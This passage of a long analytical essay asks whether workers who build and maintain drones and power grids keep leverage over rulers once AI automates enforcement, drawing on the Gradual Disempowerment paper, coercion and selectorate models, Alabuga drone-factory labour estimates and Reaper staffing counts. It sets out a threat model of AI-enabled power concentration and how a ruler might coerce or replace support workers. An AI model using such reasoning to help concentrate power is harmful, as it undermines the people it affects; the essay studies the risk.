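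*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how that accountability works. States needed educated workers and motivated soldiers, so they built schools and extended political rights, which the paper credits with helping South Korea and Taiwan become democracies. Security forces restrain a government because they might overthrow it, or stand aside while others do, if it does too much harm to the population they come from, and because individuals can refuse particular orders. Automated forces would weaken both restraints. Unions would also lose leverage, because employers could turn to AI workers. Past regimes that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed, and the paper warns that even this limit could disappear.

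The comparison with oil states supports only part of this view, that a government with another source of money can neglect its taxpayers. Oil states still have human soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues note that their rulers use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A government that taxed AI companies could likewise stop depending on ordinary taxpayers long before it stopped depending on electricians, so power workers might keep their influence after voters had lost theirs.

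Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that Kulveit and colleagues leave out resistance, describing many processes that reinforce the loss of human power and none that slow it down. He thinks people would respond to what they expect AI to do, so serious conflict could break out before the technology arrives. He presents his historical examples mainly as illustrations, and he doesn't estimate how likely such a conflict is or who would win it.

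Kulveit and colleagues expect weak resistance because companies that profit from automation would use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion, making it harder for people to organise. Binder adds that a ban in one place would drive factories to neighbouring places, and that a country that refused robots would soon face rivals with far more industry and weapons. The full effect of that competition would take years, whereas power workers can make demands while the new power stations are still being built. On Binder's figures, they would have about four years before electricity output doubled, and their bargaining position would weaken as robots took over the work.

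## The view that rulers can keep the workers and stop them refusing

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks Western governments have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them. A pessimist can agree that rulers will still need mechanics and grid operators without accepting that this will protect them, since Caribbean planters needed their slaves and treated them brutally anyway.

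Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, write that for most of human history, most work was done under the threat of force. They cite an International Labour Organization estimate of more than 12.3 million forced labourers worldwide at that time, a fifth of them coerced by states, largely into military service.

Workers have leverage only if the ruler can't wait out their strike, find other people to do the work or force the strikers to do it. A ruler can also prevent a strike by paying the workers so well that they don't want to strike.

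### Waiting out a strike

The hypothetical fleet of 100,000 drones loses 25,000 a year to wear, so a reserve of 25,000 new drones would replace the losses during a year-long strike at the factories. Building the reserve would take 5 million hours of labor, or about 2,800 people working for a year.

The same reserve would not last long in a strike by mechanics. If every unrepaired fault grounds a drone, the ruler would need 525,000 replacements a year to keep 100,000 flying, and would use up the reserve in about two and a half weeks. A strike by power workers would be even harder to withstand, because a government can store coal but very little electricity.

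Buying drones and chips abroad moves the work to people a domestic union can't easily reach. But the ruler can't threaten those workers either, and he depends on the seller's government. Skydio, a drone maker, had the same dependence and lost its battery supply when Beijing suspended it. Buying from several sellers in different countries would protect the ruler better than relying on one.

### Loyalty and replacements

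Political scientists have a theory of why rulers can spend less to keep supporters loyal when those supporters are easy to replace. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) defines the winning coalition as the people whose support keeps a ruler in office, and the selectorate as everyone with a chance of joining that coalition. A ruler falls when members of his coalition defect to a rival and he can't quickly replace them. After Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate was 197 barons and the pope. In the Soviet Union it was close to the whole electorate, so the leadership could easily replace anyone disloyal.

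Members of the coalition receive privileges, such as favours in business and opportunities for corruption. Before backing a rival, they have to consider whether he would keep them on after winning. Suppose the privileges are worth $100,000 a year and the rival will pick his coalition of 1,000 at random from the selectorate. If the selectorate has 2,000 people, a defector has an even chance of a place, worth $50,000 a year on average. If it has a million, the chance is one in a thousand, worth $100 a year on average, so the sitting ruler can keep his supporters loyal at much lower cost. A ruler who cares only about staying in office therefore wants a small coalition and a large selectorate, while the coalition's members would prefer the selectorate to be small too.

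The theory is about political supporters, but a technician who can ground the drones is in a similar position. A ruler would want to train many more mechanics and grid operators than he employs, and the existing staff would want to keep newcomers out. If few people can do the work, the technicians resemble the barons and the ruler has to pay them well, which he can afford if there aren't many of them. An extra $100,000 a year for each of the hypothetical fleet's 5,600 workers would cost $560 million, but the same bonus for a million workers would cost $100 billion.

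Replacements also have to be ready in time, and a recruit who needs two years of training is no help if half the fleet is out of action in seven weeks. The theory describes someone deciding whether to desert one ruler for another, but strikers who want higher pay don't need a rival to back. If they all stop work at once, the ruler has to replace them all at once.

### What force buys an employer

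Acemoglu and Wolitzky model an employer who can threaten as well as pay. He chooses an amount of force, which they call "guns", and offers a worker a wage if the work succeeds and a punishment if it fails. If she refuses, she suffers the force and then escapes to her best alternative. She therefore accepts when:

expected pay − expected punishment − cost of effort ≥ value of her alternative − force

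If a free job elsewhere is worth 50 to a worker, and force would leave her 10 worse off if she refused, she will accept any offer worth at least 40. "Guns" also stand for guards, confiscated identity papers, friendly courts and hired strikebreakers. Putting a power station under military law would work the same way, because a striker could then face prison as a deserter.

Force costs the employer money, but each extra unit lets him cut by one unit the wage he pays when the work succeeds. If the worker succeeds eight times in ten, an extra unit of force saves him 0.8 units of wages on average, so he adds force until the next unit would cost more than that.

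In the model, an employer uses less force on workers who have good alternatives, though one might expect him to use more to stop them leaving. Such workers are expensive to motivate, so he settles for less effort from them and the work succeeds less often. If it succeeds only half the time, an extra unit of force saves him 0.5 on average.

The employer also uses more force when force is cheap. A ruler whose drones already patrol the streets could station a few at the depot gates for little extra money, so automating frontline enforcement could make it cheaper to coerce the support workers.

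Workers' alternatives get worse when other employers use force too. If half of those who escape end up with another employer who uses the same force, a worker has to escape twice on average to reach the free job, which is worth 50 to her. She loses 10 each time, so refusing is worth 30. If four in five do, she has to escape five times on average, and refusing is worth nothing. A government that controlled every employer and closed its borders could put its technicians in this position.

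### Scarce workers

The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that slavery and serfdom are more likely where labour is scarce, because free workers would be expensive to hire. Europeans introduced slavery to Caribbean islands whose populations had collapsed early in colonisation. But historians have also credited the labour shortage after the Black Death with weakening serfdom in western Europe.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model can account for both outcomes. When workers are scarce, what they produce sells for more, which makes force more profitable, but their opportunities elsewhere also improve, which makes it less profitable. The result depends on which effect is larger. Western European serfs could run away to towns. Eastern Europe had fewer and weaker towns, and western buyers wanted its crops, so lords there probably gained more from force when the population fell.

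By the same reasoning, a shortage of drone mechanics would protect them if civilian firms were competing to hire them and they were free to leave. If the state were the only employer, the shortage would give it more reason to use force.

### Why skilled workers are harder to force

The blog post *The economics of child soldiering* (Blattman, 2010) summarises a theory of rebel recruitment that Blattman developed with Bernd Beber. In this theory, able people know they have good alternatives, so they run away from a group that coerces them. Threats and tricks work only on recruits of low ability. A chip engineer's ability therefore protects her from coercion only as long as she has somewhere else to go.

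Acemoglu and Wolitzky give another reason why force works badly on skilled workers. If a coerced worker gets better at a job that is useful only to her employer, he gains more from forcing her and uses more force. She therefore has reason to avoid learning the job well, and even to sabotage his equipment, but good reason to learn skills she could sell elsewhere. In their model, workers choose what to learn before the employer chooses how much force to use, so a technician who already knows the job can no longer protect herself by not learning it. A ruler might therefore keep a power station running for years with the staff he had seized, then struggle to train their successors.

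Threats may also be a poor way to get careful work. The economist Stefano Fenoaltea, in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (1984), distinguished work that mainly takes effort from work that mainly takes care, and compared supervision and pain with ordinary rewards as ways to motivate each. According to Acemoglu and Wolitzky, he thought punishment was psychologically ill-suited to motivating care, and gave the example of galleys that used free crews because the better arrangement of oars required skilled rowers. A guard can see whether a prisoner is carrying boxes, but may not notice a loose connector in a drone until the drone crashes.

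A ruler can bring in skilled foreigners, but they may not obey him. Alessandro Stanziani's *Bondage* describes an attempt to build ships on Prince Potemkin's estate at Krichev, in the Russian Empire, where the serfs lacked the skills. Twenty skilled workers arrived from Britain in 1785, and they and their foremen largely ignored instructions and working hours. Their supervisor called them "a Newcastle mob". This is only one case, but it shows the difficulty of hiring people who have a trade and a home to return to. A harsher ruler could confiscate their passports, or use captives, as Germany did in its weapons factories during the Second World War.

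### Unskilled workers with earpieces

Software could remove much of the protection that skill gives workers. Cotra and Lee discussed an arrangement in which AI systems would direct unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee thought it possible in theory, but he hoped people wouldn't put up with it.

In their Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar suggest that workers directed in this way might become easier to substitute for one another, which would narrow the gaps between their wages. They think wages for physical work might rise at the same time. In selectorate theory's terms, the pool of possible technicians would grow from the few thousand people who know a particular machine to almost anyone who can work with their hands.

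The cameras would also affect an employer's decision about how much force to use. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the employer can't dictate how hard people work, so he has to reward success. They note that if he could dictate effort, his use of force would no longer depend on workers' alternatives. Each unit of force would then save him a full unit of wages, instead of 0.8 or 0.5. A camera that let software check every movement would bring an employer closer to dictating effort, though it might still miss a badly seated connector.

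The software runs on machines that need electricity and a network. It could guide replacement workers during a strike at a repair depot, but if a strike cut power to the data centre, it would be unavailable when the ruler needed it to restart the grid, unless he had kept a copy running on separate power.

### How few people might be enough

In an online debate about armed robots, one participant tried to estimate how many people a tyrant would need to build a robot army. The commenter used Microsoft's 97,811 employees to represent the programmers and Boeing's 171,700 to represent the factory workers. Together they equal 0.22 percent of the 120 million Americans fit for military service. The commenter doubled that share to allow for maintenance and logistics, which gave about one person in 200, and thought a group of that size might be willing.

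Another participant objected that the actual armed forces number a few million. The doubled workforce is 18 percent of three million soldiers. Neither percentage is much use for estimating how many people a drone force needs, because nobody had shown that a robot army needs as many people as Microsoft and Boeing employ, and the total leaves out their suppliers. Willing workers are also less useful to a ruler if they lack the skills he needs. If one person in 200 would work for a tyrant and 20,000 people can run the country's grid control rooms, he can expect about 100 of them to work for him.

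A tyrant may not need volunteers, however. Other participants pointed out that an elected government could build the army in the ordinary way and a tyrant could take it over later, when the workers were already in their jobs.

The commenter also suggested that the robots could coerce their own mechanics. A sceptic asked how, since someone has to fuel and launch the drones that threaten the crew. The answer was to start with a small loyal group, whose drones would coerce a larger group into operating more drones, and so on. This works only if a crew's drones can guard more people than the crew contains. If ten people can run enough drones to guard 50, those 50 can be made to guard 250, and after four steps more than 6,000 people are under guard, enough to staff the hypothetical fleet. If ten people's drones can guard only eight, the group cannot grow. Even if the method works, the ruler still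 depends on the first ten people, whom no drones guard.

Those ten are the kind of willing defectors that Cotra worries about once AI systems need only thousands or hundreds of people. A human ruler who needs so few people is safer only if he can control nearly all of them.

### Where the three views part

People who expect workers to keep their power, people who expect robots to replace them and people who expect rulers to control them disagree on five points:

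- How many people each link in the chain needs. Lee expects millions, scattered over many sites. Binder expects robots to do nearly all the work. A ruler who plans to bribe or guard his technicians needs the number to be small, but it doesn't have to be zero.
- How long the machines last without those people. A fleet that lasts for years gives a ruler time to train replacements or install robots, and a grid that fails within hours doesn't.
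- Whether the workers can act together. Mitchell's miners, dockers and railwaymen did, whereas the models of loyalty and coercion describe people who decide alone.
- Whether a ruler can force or replace them. This depends on how long the job takes to learn, how much care it requires and whether the workers can leave.
- Whether robots can take over. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that removing all the people from any major sector of the economy would still cut its output by 100 percent. She calls the moment when machines could first produce something by themselves "adequacy". A ruler facing a strike wouldn't need robots as good as his workers. He would need adequate ones in every essential link, producing enough to keep the apparatus running until the strikers gave in.

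## How many people it takes to mass-produce drones

Russia's main drone factory offers a rough check on the 200 hours of labour assumed for each drone in the invented fleet, because dividing its staff by its output gives an estimate of the hours per drone. The factory is in Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan about 1,200 kilometres from the front in Ukraine. Its main product has been the Geran-2, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed-136. DroneXL (2026) describes the Geran-2 as a delta-winged, one-way attack drone weighing roughly 440 pounds. Alabuga keeps its output secret, but hackers and journalists have obtained some of its internal plans, and satellite images show its growth.

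### The staffing plan

Alabuga planned to have more than 1,100 people on its daytime shift, including designers and managers, according to leaked documents from 2023 cited in *Youth Exploited for Military Drone Production at the Alabuga Special Economic Zone* (Faragasso and Albright, 2024). Faragasso and Albright calculate that students and foreign recruits, many of whom the company hired under false pretences, would make up at least 70 percent of the total.

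At first the company could not find enough of these people. In December 2022 its drone projects needed 479 workers but had hired 16. A deputy director complained to the personnel department that the shortage was disrupting the schedule. In January almost three-quarters of the posts were still empty, with the worst gaps in leadership positions.

A leaked presentation describes staff working in small teams. An engineering or management team had one lead specialist, two senior specialists and four interns. Teams on the simplest airframe work, where Alabuga put its foreign recruits, had the same three specialists and eight trainees. Good second-year students could become senior specialists, so promotion could be quick. Even so, lead and senior specialists were harder to find than trainees, and a strike by the specialists would probably have hurt the plant more.

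### Work on the line

Yann's *Child Labor, Gold and Iranian Spare Parts* describes the factory floor using documents that hackers took from an Iranian company. Workers cut carbon cloth, bond it into fuselage parts, machine the parts and paint them. Three parallel lines make fuselages, and workers on a fourth install the fuel system, mechanical parts and electronics. Others inspect the finished work, and workers on another floor make piston engines.

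Faragasso and Albright consider the airframe the most labour-intensive part of the drone. Building it takes many steps, but they are simple and newcomers can learn them quickly on the job. Students and recruits took part in every stage of making the Shahed. At a smaller company in the same building, they also assembled electronics and tested reconnaissance drones.

The first group, at least 100 students and ten staff, spent two months in Iran in 2023 learning to make the airframe. Yann reports that the agreement with Iran provided for 300,000 hours of training there and another 300,000 in Russia. That is 100 hours of training for each of the 6,000 drones in the contract, half the total labour per drone in the invented example.

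### Planned hours for each drone

According to Yann, Alabuga planned to run the plant every day of the year in three eight-hour shifts of 882 people. Each shift is smaller than the day shift in Faragasso and Albright's documents, perhaps because the documents' figure also includes 242 engineers and managers, who may not have worked at night.

Three full shifts supply 21,168 hours of work a day. Over the contract's two and a half years, that would be about 19.3 million hours, or about 3,200 for each of the 6,000 drones. The plant was also supposed to be able to build ten drones a day, and at that rate each would take about 2,100 hours. Both figures are calculated from the plan rather than measured.

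These figures could be too high or too low. Alabuga did not fill every post at the start, which would make the true figure lower. But it also did not plan to build all 6,000 drones itself. CSIS's *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory* (2026) gives the planned split: 600 would arrive from Iran, about 1,300 would use airframes made at the plant, and about 4,000 would have both airframes and major components made there. Work on the imported parts happened in Iran, so a drone built entirely in Russia would need more hours than the average.

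A much smaller estimate is possible. Odessa Journal's *Journalists have exposed more than 2,000 individuals* cites leaked information that the plant employed about 1,200 people. If that was the whole workforce and each person worked 1,800 hours a year, each drone would take about 860 hours of labor at a rate of 2,500 drones a year.

The factory's budget suggests that 860 hours per drone is too low. In a leaked presentation, a fully Russian-made drone would cost 4.4 million rubles, including 1.9 million for wages. Faragasso and Albright found an advertisement offering inexperienced workers 86,000 rubles a month. At that rate, 1.9 million rubles would pay for about 3,300 hours. At 150,000 rubles a month, which recruiters were advertising to students by 2026, it would pay for 1,900. If each drone took only 860 hours, the average employee would have to earn about 330,000 rubles a month to use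 up the wage budget, more than the 260,000 that Alabuga offered a deputy project manager. Payroll taxes would explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

### Hours for each drone since production grew

The plant soon built drones faster than planned. Albright, Anokhin and Faragasso (2024), in *Alabuga’s Production Rate of Shahed 136 Drones*, estimated output from the number of drones that Ukraine's air force saw, assuming that Russia launched every drone Alabuga built. Their estimates were about 256 drones a month from April to December 2023 and 444 a month in the first eight months of 2024, against planned rates of 148 and 226. Alabuga delivered the 6,000th drone about a year early. CNN's count, reported in The Kyiv Independent's *Russia ramps up production of Shahed drones, decoys at Tatarstan plant*, was higher, at 5,760 drones in the first nine months of 2024, or 640 a month.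 If the plant still had only its planned staff in 2024, the two rates for that year would mean between 1,000 and 1,450 hours of work per drone.

The staff is unlikely to have stayed the same size. By mid-2025 Alabuga had more than 25,000 employees and wanted 50,000, according to *We Must Cut Off the Labor Sources of Russia’s War Machine*, an opinion article from the Ukrainian think tank USCC. In May 2025 the plant was making a reported 5,200 attack drones and decoys a month, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's 'largest and most secret' drone factory showcased in Kremlin-media propaganda video*. CSIS cites reports of more than 5,500 a month by early 2026 and estimates from satellite photographs that the finished dormitories could house about 20,000 workers.

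Ukrainian military intelligence estimates that Russia makes about 10,000 drones a month, some 4,000 of them with jet engines, according to Centrum.cz's *Rusko obehnalo továrnu na Gerany frontovou obranou* (October 2026). These are the newest figures, but they come from one side in the war and cover the whole country. Alabuga assembles the jet models too, but it is not the only plant.

The table assumes 150 hours of work per person per month. All the hours per drone are arithmetic.

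| Period | Workers | Drones a month | Hours per drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 plan, contract pace | three daily shifts of 882 | 200 | about 3,200 |
| 2023 plan, ten drones a day | three daily shifts of 882 | about 300 | about 2,100 |
| Mid-2025 | 25,000 | 5,200, with decoys | about 720 |
| Early 2026, dormitory places | 20,000 | 5,500 | about 550 |
| Early 2026, if Alabuga reached its hiring target | 50,000 | 5,500 | about 1,400 |
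| Autumn 2026, hiring target and all Russian output | 50,000 | 10,000 | about 750 |

The later rows include decoys, so they understate the labour needed for a real Geran. The Gerbera, a plywood and foam decoy that looks like a Geran on radar, reportedly costs a tenth as much to make. Russia planned 60,000 long-range drones and 50,000 decoys for 2026, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's high-security economic zone*. If half of the 5,200 machines a month in 2025 were decoys, and each took a tenth of the labour, the hours for a real Geran would rise from 720 to about 1,300.

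Counting only the people who make drones would lower the figure of 1,300 hours. Alabuga also employs builders, guards and teachers, and has civilian factories. Faragasso and Albright estimated that more than 90 percent of its foreign recruits worked on drones, but only about a third of its students. If half of the 25,000 employees made drones, the figure would fall to 650 hours. Long shifts would raise it. This evidence can only narrow the range to perhaps 500 to 1,500 hours for a Geran.

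Even the top of that range is well below the plan. Practice and better equipment may explain the fall, though the planners may also have asked for more people than the job needed. The plant has also taken on more of the work itself. *Russia lifts lid on secretive drone factory* (Sebastian, Cotovio and colleagues, 2025) describes a state television programme in which Alabuga's director says the plant now makes engines from aluminium bars and fuselages from carbon fibre and fibreglass. He also says it produces nine times as many drones as originally planned, but he was speaking in a promotional film and gave no figures for staff.

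### Labour in the bought-in parts

Alabuga's payroll doesn't include the people who make the parts it buys. Albright and colleagues found in 2024 that the vast majority of the electronic components for navigating and resisting jamming came from abroad, while other Russian firms were probably making the warheads. Russia has since switched to plentiful Chinese components, according to USCC. The Geran-4's jet engine is a Russian-made copy of a Chinese design, and a Chinese firm supplies the modems that link drones in flight.

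The leaked budget gives a rough way to estimate the missing hours. Besides the 1.9 million rubles for wages, it allows 2.5 million for everything else:

- 800,000 for rigging and metal
- 500,000 for electronic components
- 500,000 for composites
- 300,000 for the warhead
- 400,000 for other expenses

Some of that money becomes wages at the suppliers and at their suppliers, and the rest goes to profit, energy and equipment. If half became wages, and those workers earned as much per hour as Alabuga's, making the parts would take about two-thirds as many hours as the work at Alabuga. A drone that takes 1,000 hours at the plant would then take about 1,660 in total. If the suppliers' workers earned half as much per hour, the total would be about 2,300. The one-half wage share is an assumption, and the budget dates from a plan to make everything in Russia, so the real prices of Chinese parts could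 change these totals a good deal.

Some essential materials take few hours of labour per drone. Báo Mới's *Nga có thể tăng gần 80% sản lượng UAV tự sát Geran* reports that Russia plans a new carbon-fibre line with a capacity of 500 tonnes a year, which David Albright estimates would be enough for about 28,000 airframes, or about 18 kilograms each. If the line employed 500 people (an invented number), the fibre for each drone would take about 32 hours of labour.

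The magnets in a patrol drone's four small electric motors take even less material, 20 to 60 grams in total. The hypothetical fleet of 100,000 would therefore need two to six tonnes, a tiny order for the magnet industry. Filling it would take very few workers, though China's near-monopoly on magnets would still give them leverage.

### Small drones and automated lines

Ukraine relies much more on small first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a video headset. They are far simpler than a Geran. In a workshop, a worker bolts motors to a flat carbon-fibre frame, solders the wires to a few circuit boards, loads the software and tests the drone. Nearly all the parts arrive finished, so workshop workers do only a small share of the total labour.

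President Volodymyr Zelensky said in October 2024 that Ukraine had the capacity to make four million drones a year. Assembling that many would take about 2,200 full-time workers if each drone took one hour, and about 11,000 if each took five. Cutting the assembly time from five hours to two and a half would free about 5,500 workers, but it wouldn't reduce the labor needed to make the motors, batteries and circuit boards, most of which come from China.

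Machines already do much of the work of making those Chinese parts, such as placing components on circuit boards and winding the wire in motors. Soldering cables, fitting odd-shaped pieces and finding faults are harder to automate. The Alabuga drone factory is somewhere between a workshop and an automated plant. A presenter on Russian state television said that "hundreds of machines and thousands of workers" kept it going, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Defense Ministry Publishes Rare Footage of Tatarstan Drone Factory Employing Teens*.

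When the American arms company Anduril announced a factory in Ohio in January 2025, it expected to employ about 4,000 people and make tens of thousands of autonomous weapons and aircraft a year. Each would take about 360 hours of work if the factory made 20,000 a year, or about 140 hours if it made 50,000. These figures are based on a company's hopes for a mix of products of different sizes, so they aren't directly comparable with Alabuga's. Still, Anduril expected to need thousands of people even at a new factory in a rich country, where companies have strong reasons to save labour.

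Automating one stage of production helps less once the other stages take up most of the hours. If a drone takes 1,000 hours to build, 600 of them on the airframe, and new machines do 90 percent of the airframe work, the total falls to 460 hours. Further airframe automation can then save at most another 60. A simpler design may save more. The Gerbera has no carbon-fibre fuselage to lay up, and if its labour falls in proportion to its cost, it takes a tenth of the hours without any advance in robotics. It carries much less and breaks more easily, but a police force that wanted cameras in the air might accept that.

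### What a war uses up and what a police force would

Russia can use each Geran drone only once. Ukraine shot down about 86 percent of those that Russia launched between April 2023 and August 2024, according to Albright and colleagues, and the rest exploded or crashed. Russia therefore launched about 7.1 drones for each one that got through, which took about 7,100 hours of work at 1,000 hours per drone.

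In 2025 Russia launched more than 50,000 drones at Ukraine, and almost 30,000 of them were versions of the Shahed, according to Radio Svoboda's *Місце, де РФ виробляє дрони. ОЕЗ «Алабуга» розширилася на 340 гектарів*. Making 30,000 drones a year at 1,000 hours each takes about 16,700 full-time workers, and Russia needs them for as long as it keeps attacking at this rate. A police force with 30,000 reusable drones that lasted four years would need to replace 7,500 a year. Even if each of those also took 1,000 hours, about 4,200 workers could make them.

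A patrol drone would take much less labour to build than a Geran, because it might weigh four kilograms and a Geran weighs about 200. If labour were proportional to weight and a Geran took 1,000 hours, the patrol drone would take 20. This estimate is crude, since a small drone also needs a flight controller and a camera, but the true figure is probably closer to 20 hours than to 1,000.

If each drone takes 20 hours of labor to build instead of 200, the invented fleet needs about 3,100 workers instead of about 5,600. At 1,000 hours, it needs about 16,700. At 20 hours, repair is about nine-tenths of the work, so the number of factory workers has little effect on the total once the state has built its fleet. At that rate, building the fleet in one year would take about 1,100 people.

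The gap between the number of workers needed to build drones for war and for policing could shrink if the population fought back by shooting down, netting or jamming police drones. Even at 20 hours of labor per drone, replacing the fleet every month would take about 13,300 workers, compared with about 280 if drones lasted four years, so a ruler facing an armed revolt would have to run a drone factory something like Alabuga.

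### Measurements that would settle the figure

To calculate the labor that goes into each Geran, the most useful record would be a payroll that separated drone makers from Alabuga's builders, guards, teachers and civilian workers, and showed the hours the drone makers actually worked. The calculation would also require a monthly count of each model produced, with decoys listed separately. Ukrainian intelligence already estimates output by model, but the public staffing figures cover all of Alabuga.

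A time study would be better still. Yann reports that the leaked files include step-by-step instructions for every stage of making the fuselage. Timing workers as they followed those instructions would show which stages take the most labour, and timing them again after another 10,000 drones would show how much faster they get with practice. Measuring the labour in imported parts would also require the same records from the factories that make the engines and electronics.

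Timing workers for a few days in several Ukrainian workshops would settle how long it takes to assemble a first-person-view drone. The observer would also need to record rejected and repaired drones, because a workshop that assembles a drone in two hours but has to rebuild one in five uses more than two hours of labour per finished drone. The total labour for a small drone would still depend mainly on hours worked in Chinese factories, which make the same motors and batteries for toys, power tools and electric bicycles.

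## How many people it takes to keep drones and robots working

After a drone leaves the factory, people still have to launch it, charge or refuel it, watch its video and repair it. The American armed forces have published detailed counts of the people who keep their large "unmanned" drones working. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, a 2012 report by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, states that the US Air Force had declared these aircraft its most critical staffing problem.

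### The people behind one patrol

The Air Force counts drone operations in patrols, each of which needs four aircraft to keep one over an area day and night. *Consolidating the Revolution*, a set of briefing slides (Deptula 2017), breaks down the staff of one Predator or Reaper patrol. The Predator is a propeller-driven armed drone, and the Reaper is its larger successor.

| Job | Control centre | Forward base | Intelligence hubs | Total |
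|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 10 | 4 | | 14 |
| Sensor operators | 10 | 4 | | 14 |
| Mission coordinators | 10 | | | 10 |
| Maintenance | 8 | 55 | 14 | 77 |
| Video and signals analysts | | | 42 | 42 |
| Weapons and tactics | | | 16 | 16 |
| Leadership and administration | 16 | | 23 | 39 |

The slides give totals of 54, 61 and 95 people for the three places, or 210 in all, although the jobs at the forward base add up to 63. Pilots and the sensor operators who aim the cameras make up 13 percent of the staff, while maintenance accounts for more than a third.

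These figures are at least a decade old, since The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) printed the same breakdown two years before Deptula. They also depend on who counts as part of the patrol. Air & Space Forces Magazine's undated *Apples and Oranges* gives about 170 people for a Predator or Reaper patrol. Time's *Manning Unmanned Systems*, using the Defense Science Board's chart, gives 76 maintainers and 52 analysts for a Predator patrol, and 108 and 96 for the Global Hawk, a much larger high-altitude drone. The two counts of Predator maintainers, 76 and 77, are almost identical, so the counts differ mostly in the other jobs.

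If each of the 210 people works 1,800 hours a year, an hour of patrol takes about 43 hours of labour, 16 of them in maintenance.

CSIS's 2021 paper *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*, which General Atomics, the Reaper's maker, helped to fund, lists 49 people at the control centre and 59 at the forward base. That total of 108 is slightly lower than the 115 in Deptula's earlier slides for the same two places. CSIS leaves out the analysts, because their number depends on how much video arrives rather than on whether the aircraft has a pilot on board. More than half of the people it counts are maintainers.

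The control centre needs ten pilots, whereas an ordinary round-the-clock post needs about five. CSIS attributes the difference to limits on crews' hours and to rest requirements. The forward base keeps another pilot on standby in case the aircraft has to land early, so at least two pilots are always on duty for one aircraft on patrol.

Remote control has still reduced the labour needed for each hour of flight. At their peak, Reapers each flew almost 1,500 hours a year, while most crewed surveillance aircraft fly 400 to 800. But the Air Force did not need fewer people, because commanders asked for more patrols. CSIS found that drones met previously unmet demand, while the older crewed aircraft kept flying about as much as before. If aerial surveillance took less labour per hour, a ruler might likewise order more of it and end up with as many support workers as before.

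### Why the work goes unseen

The ethnographer M. C. Elish spent more than fourteen months between 2010 and 2015 among American drone crews, commanders, contractors and engineers. In *(Dis)Placed Workers*, a working draft, Elish (2018) argues that machines seem to act by themselves only when the people who run them are hidden. The people who run drones are hidden largely by distance. Analysts work in Florida and Virginia, mechanics work near the fighting, and other staff look after satellite links and cables, though the familiar picture is of two young men in a trailer in the desert. Elish thinks the word "drone" hides these workers further by drawing attention to the aircraft, and she prefers "drone operations".

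Low status also kept the crews out of sight. The Air Force did not create a separate career track for drone pilots until 2011, ten years after the first remotely flown Predator missions. In 2013 the Pentagon announced a medal that drone crews could win. Veterans' groups objected that it would rank above awards for bravery under fire, critics nicknamed it the "Nintendo medal", and the Pentagon withdrew it within months. These disputes were about pilots, who are about one in fifteen of the staff, and hardly involved the mechanics.

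Drone crews were hard to do without, even though their work went unseen. In 2015 the Air Force had to cut its planned flights because it was short of trained pilots. Early Predator crews had no proper manuals, so they worked out their own ways around an unreliable control station and taught them to newcomers in person. Workers with this kind of unwritten knowledge are hard to replace when they strike. However, the video that crews send home also lets their superiors watch them. Elish repeats a journalist's account of General Wesley Clark phoning a commander to ask when he would deal with two tanks that Clark could see on his own screen.

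### Which jobs automation has removed

The Defense Science Board expected software to reduce work by letting one operator manage several aircraft, using sensors to warn mechanics of faults, and sorting through video. It also warned against the "Substitution Myth", the belief that a machine can take a person's place without changing other people's work. The Air Force had rushed early drones to war, used them in ways their designers had not intended, and added staff to make up for their limitations.

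Take-off and landing have changed most. Pilots used to handle both from the forward base, because a satellite signal takes about half a second to reach the aircraft and return. Reapers can now do both on autopilot. Munguia explains in *SLR*, an Air Force article, that a distant crew supervises and can step in if something goes wrong. This removes the need for the forward pilots and sensor operators, who make up eight of the 210 people in Deptula's table.

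Fewer mechanics may need to travel too. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite* describes a July 2023 exercise in which ten maintainers went to North Dakota to look after two visiting Reapers. Earlier operations had sent about 55. If ten were enough for a permanent patrol, the total staff would fall from 210 to about 157. But the exercise was much easier to support than a permanent patrol, because it lasted less than two weeks, the host base lent tractors and other equipment, and heavy repairs could wait until the aircraft went home.

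Having each crew fly several aircraft at once would save only a small share of the staff. According to Deptula's slides, 50 patrols need 570 pilots under the old system, 250 if each crew handles several aircraft, and 150 if software also flies half of the patrols. Together, the two changes would save 8.4 pilots per patrol, or 4 percent of the staff. Sparing mechanics routine errands could save as many people. A maintenance supervisor quoted by Nussbaum estimated that ending trips to fetch tools and parts would raise productivity on the flight line by 15 to 20 percent. With 77 maintainers, that would save the work of 10 to 13 people.

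Progress on multi-aircraft control, in which one crew controls several drones, has been slow. One chart in Deptula's slides dates it to 2012. In December 2023, a single crew controlled three Reapers in a demonstration in New Mexico (European Security & Defence, 2024), for about 30 minutes according to SOFX. In 2026, Army Recognition still described one crew with several drones as a plan.

Drone control stations also need people to maintain them. In 2026 a squadron of about 120 people at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada began maintaining the cockpits used to fly Reaper drones around the clock, according to EIN Presswire's *25th ACMS Shifts to 24/7 Combat Support*. The squadron rebuilt some cockpits from units in long-term storage. It had so few qualified inspectors that the group commander signed waivers allowing junior staff to certify cockpits as safe.

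### Aircraft lost and not replaced

Military Times' *Air Force MQ-9 fleet drops to 135 aircraft after Iran combat losses* (2026) reports that Reaper crews had 56 patrols to fill worldwide in May 2026. At 210 people per patrol, that is about 11,800 people. The fleet had by then shrunk to about 135 aircraft, or 2.4 per patrol. Because the patrols continued, losing aircraft did not reduce the staff in proportion, and it probably left mechanics with more heavily used aircraft.

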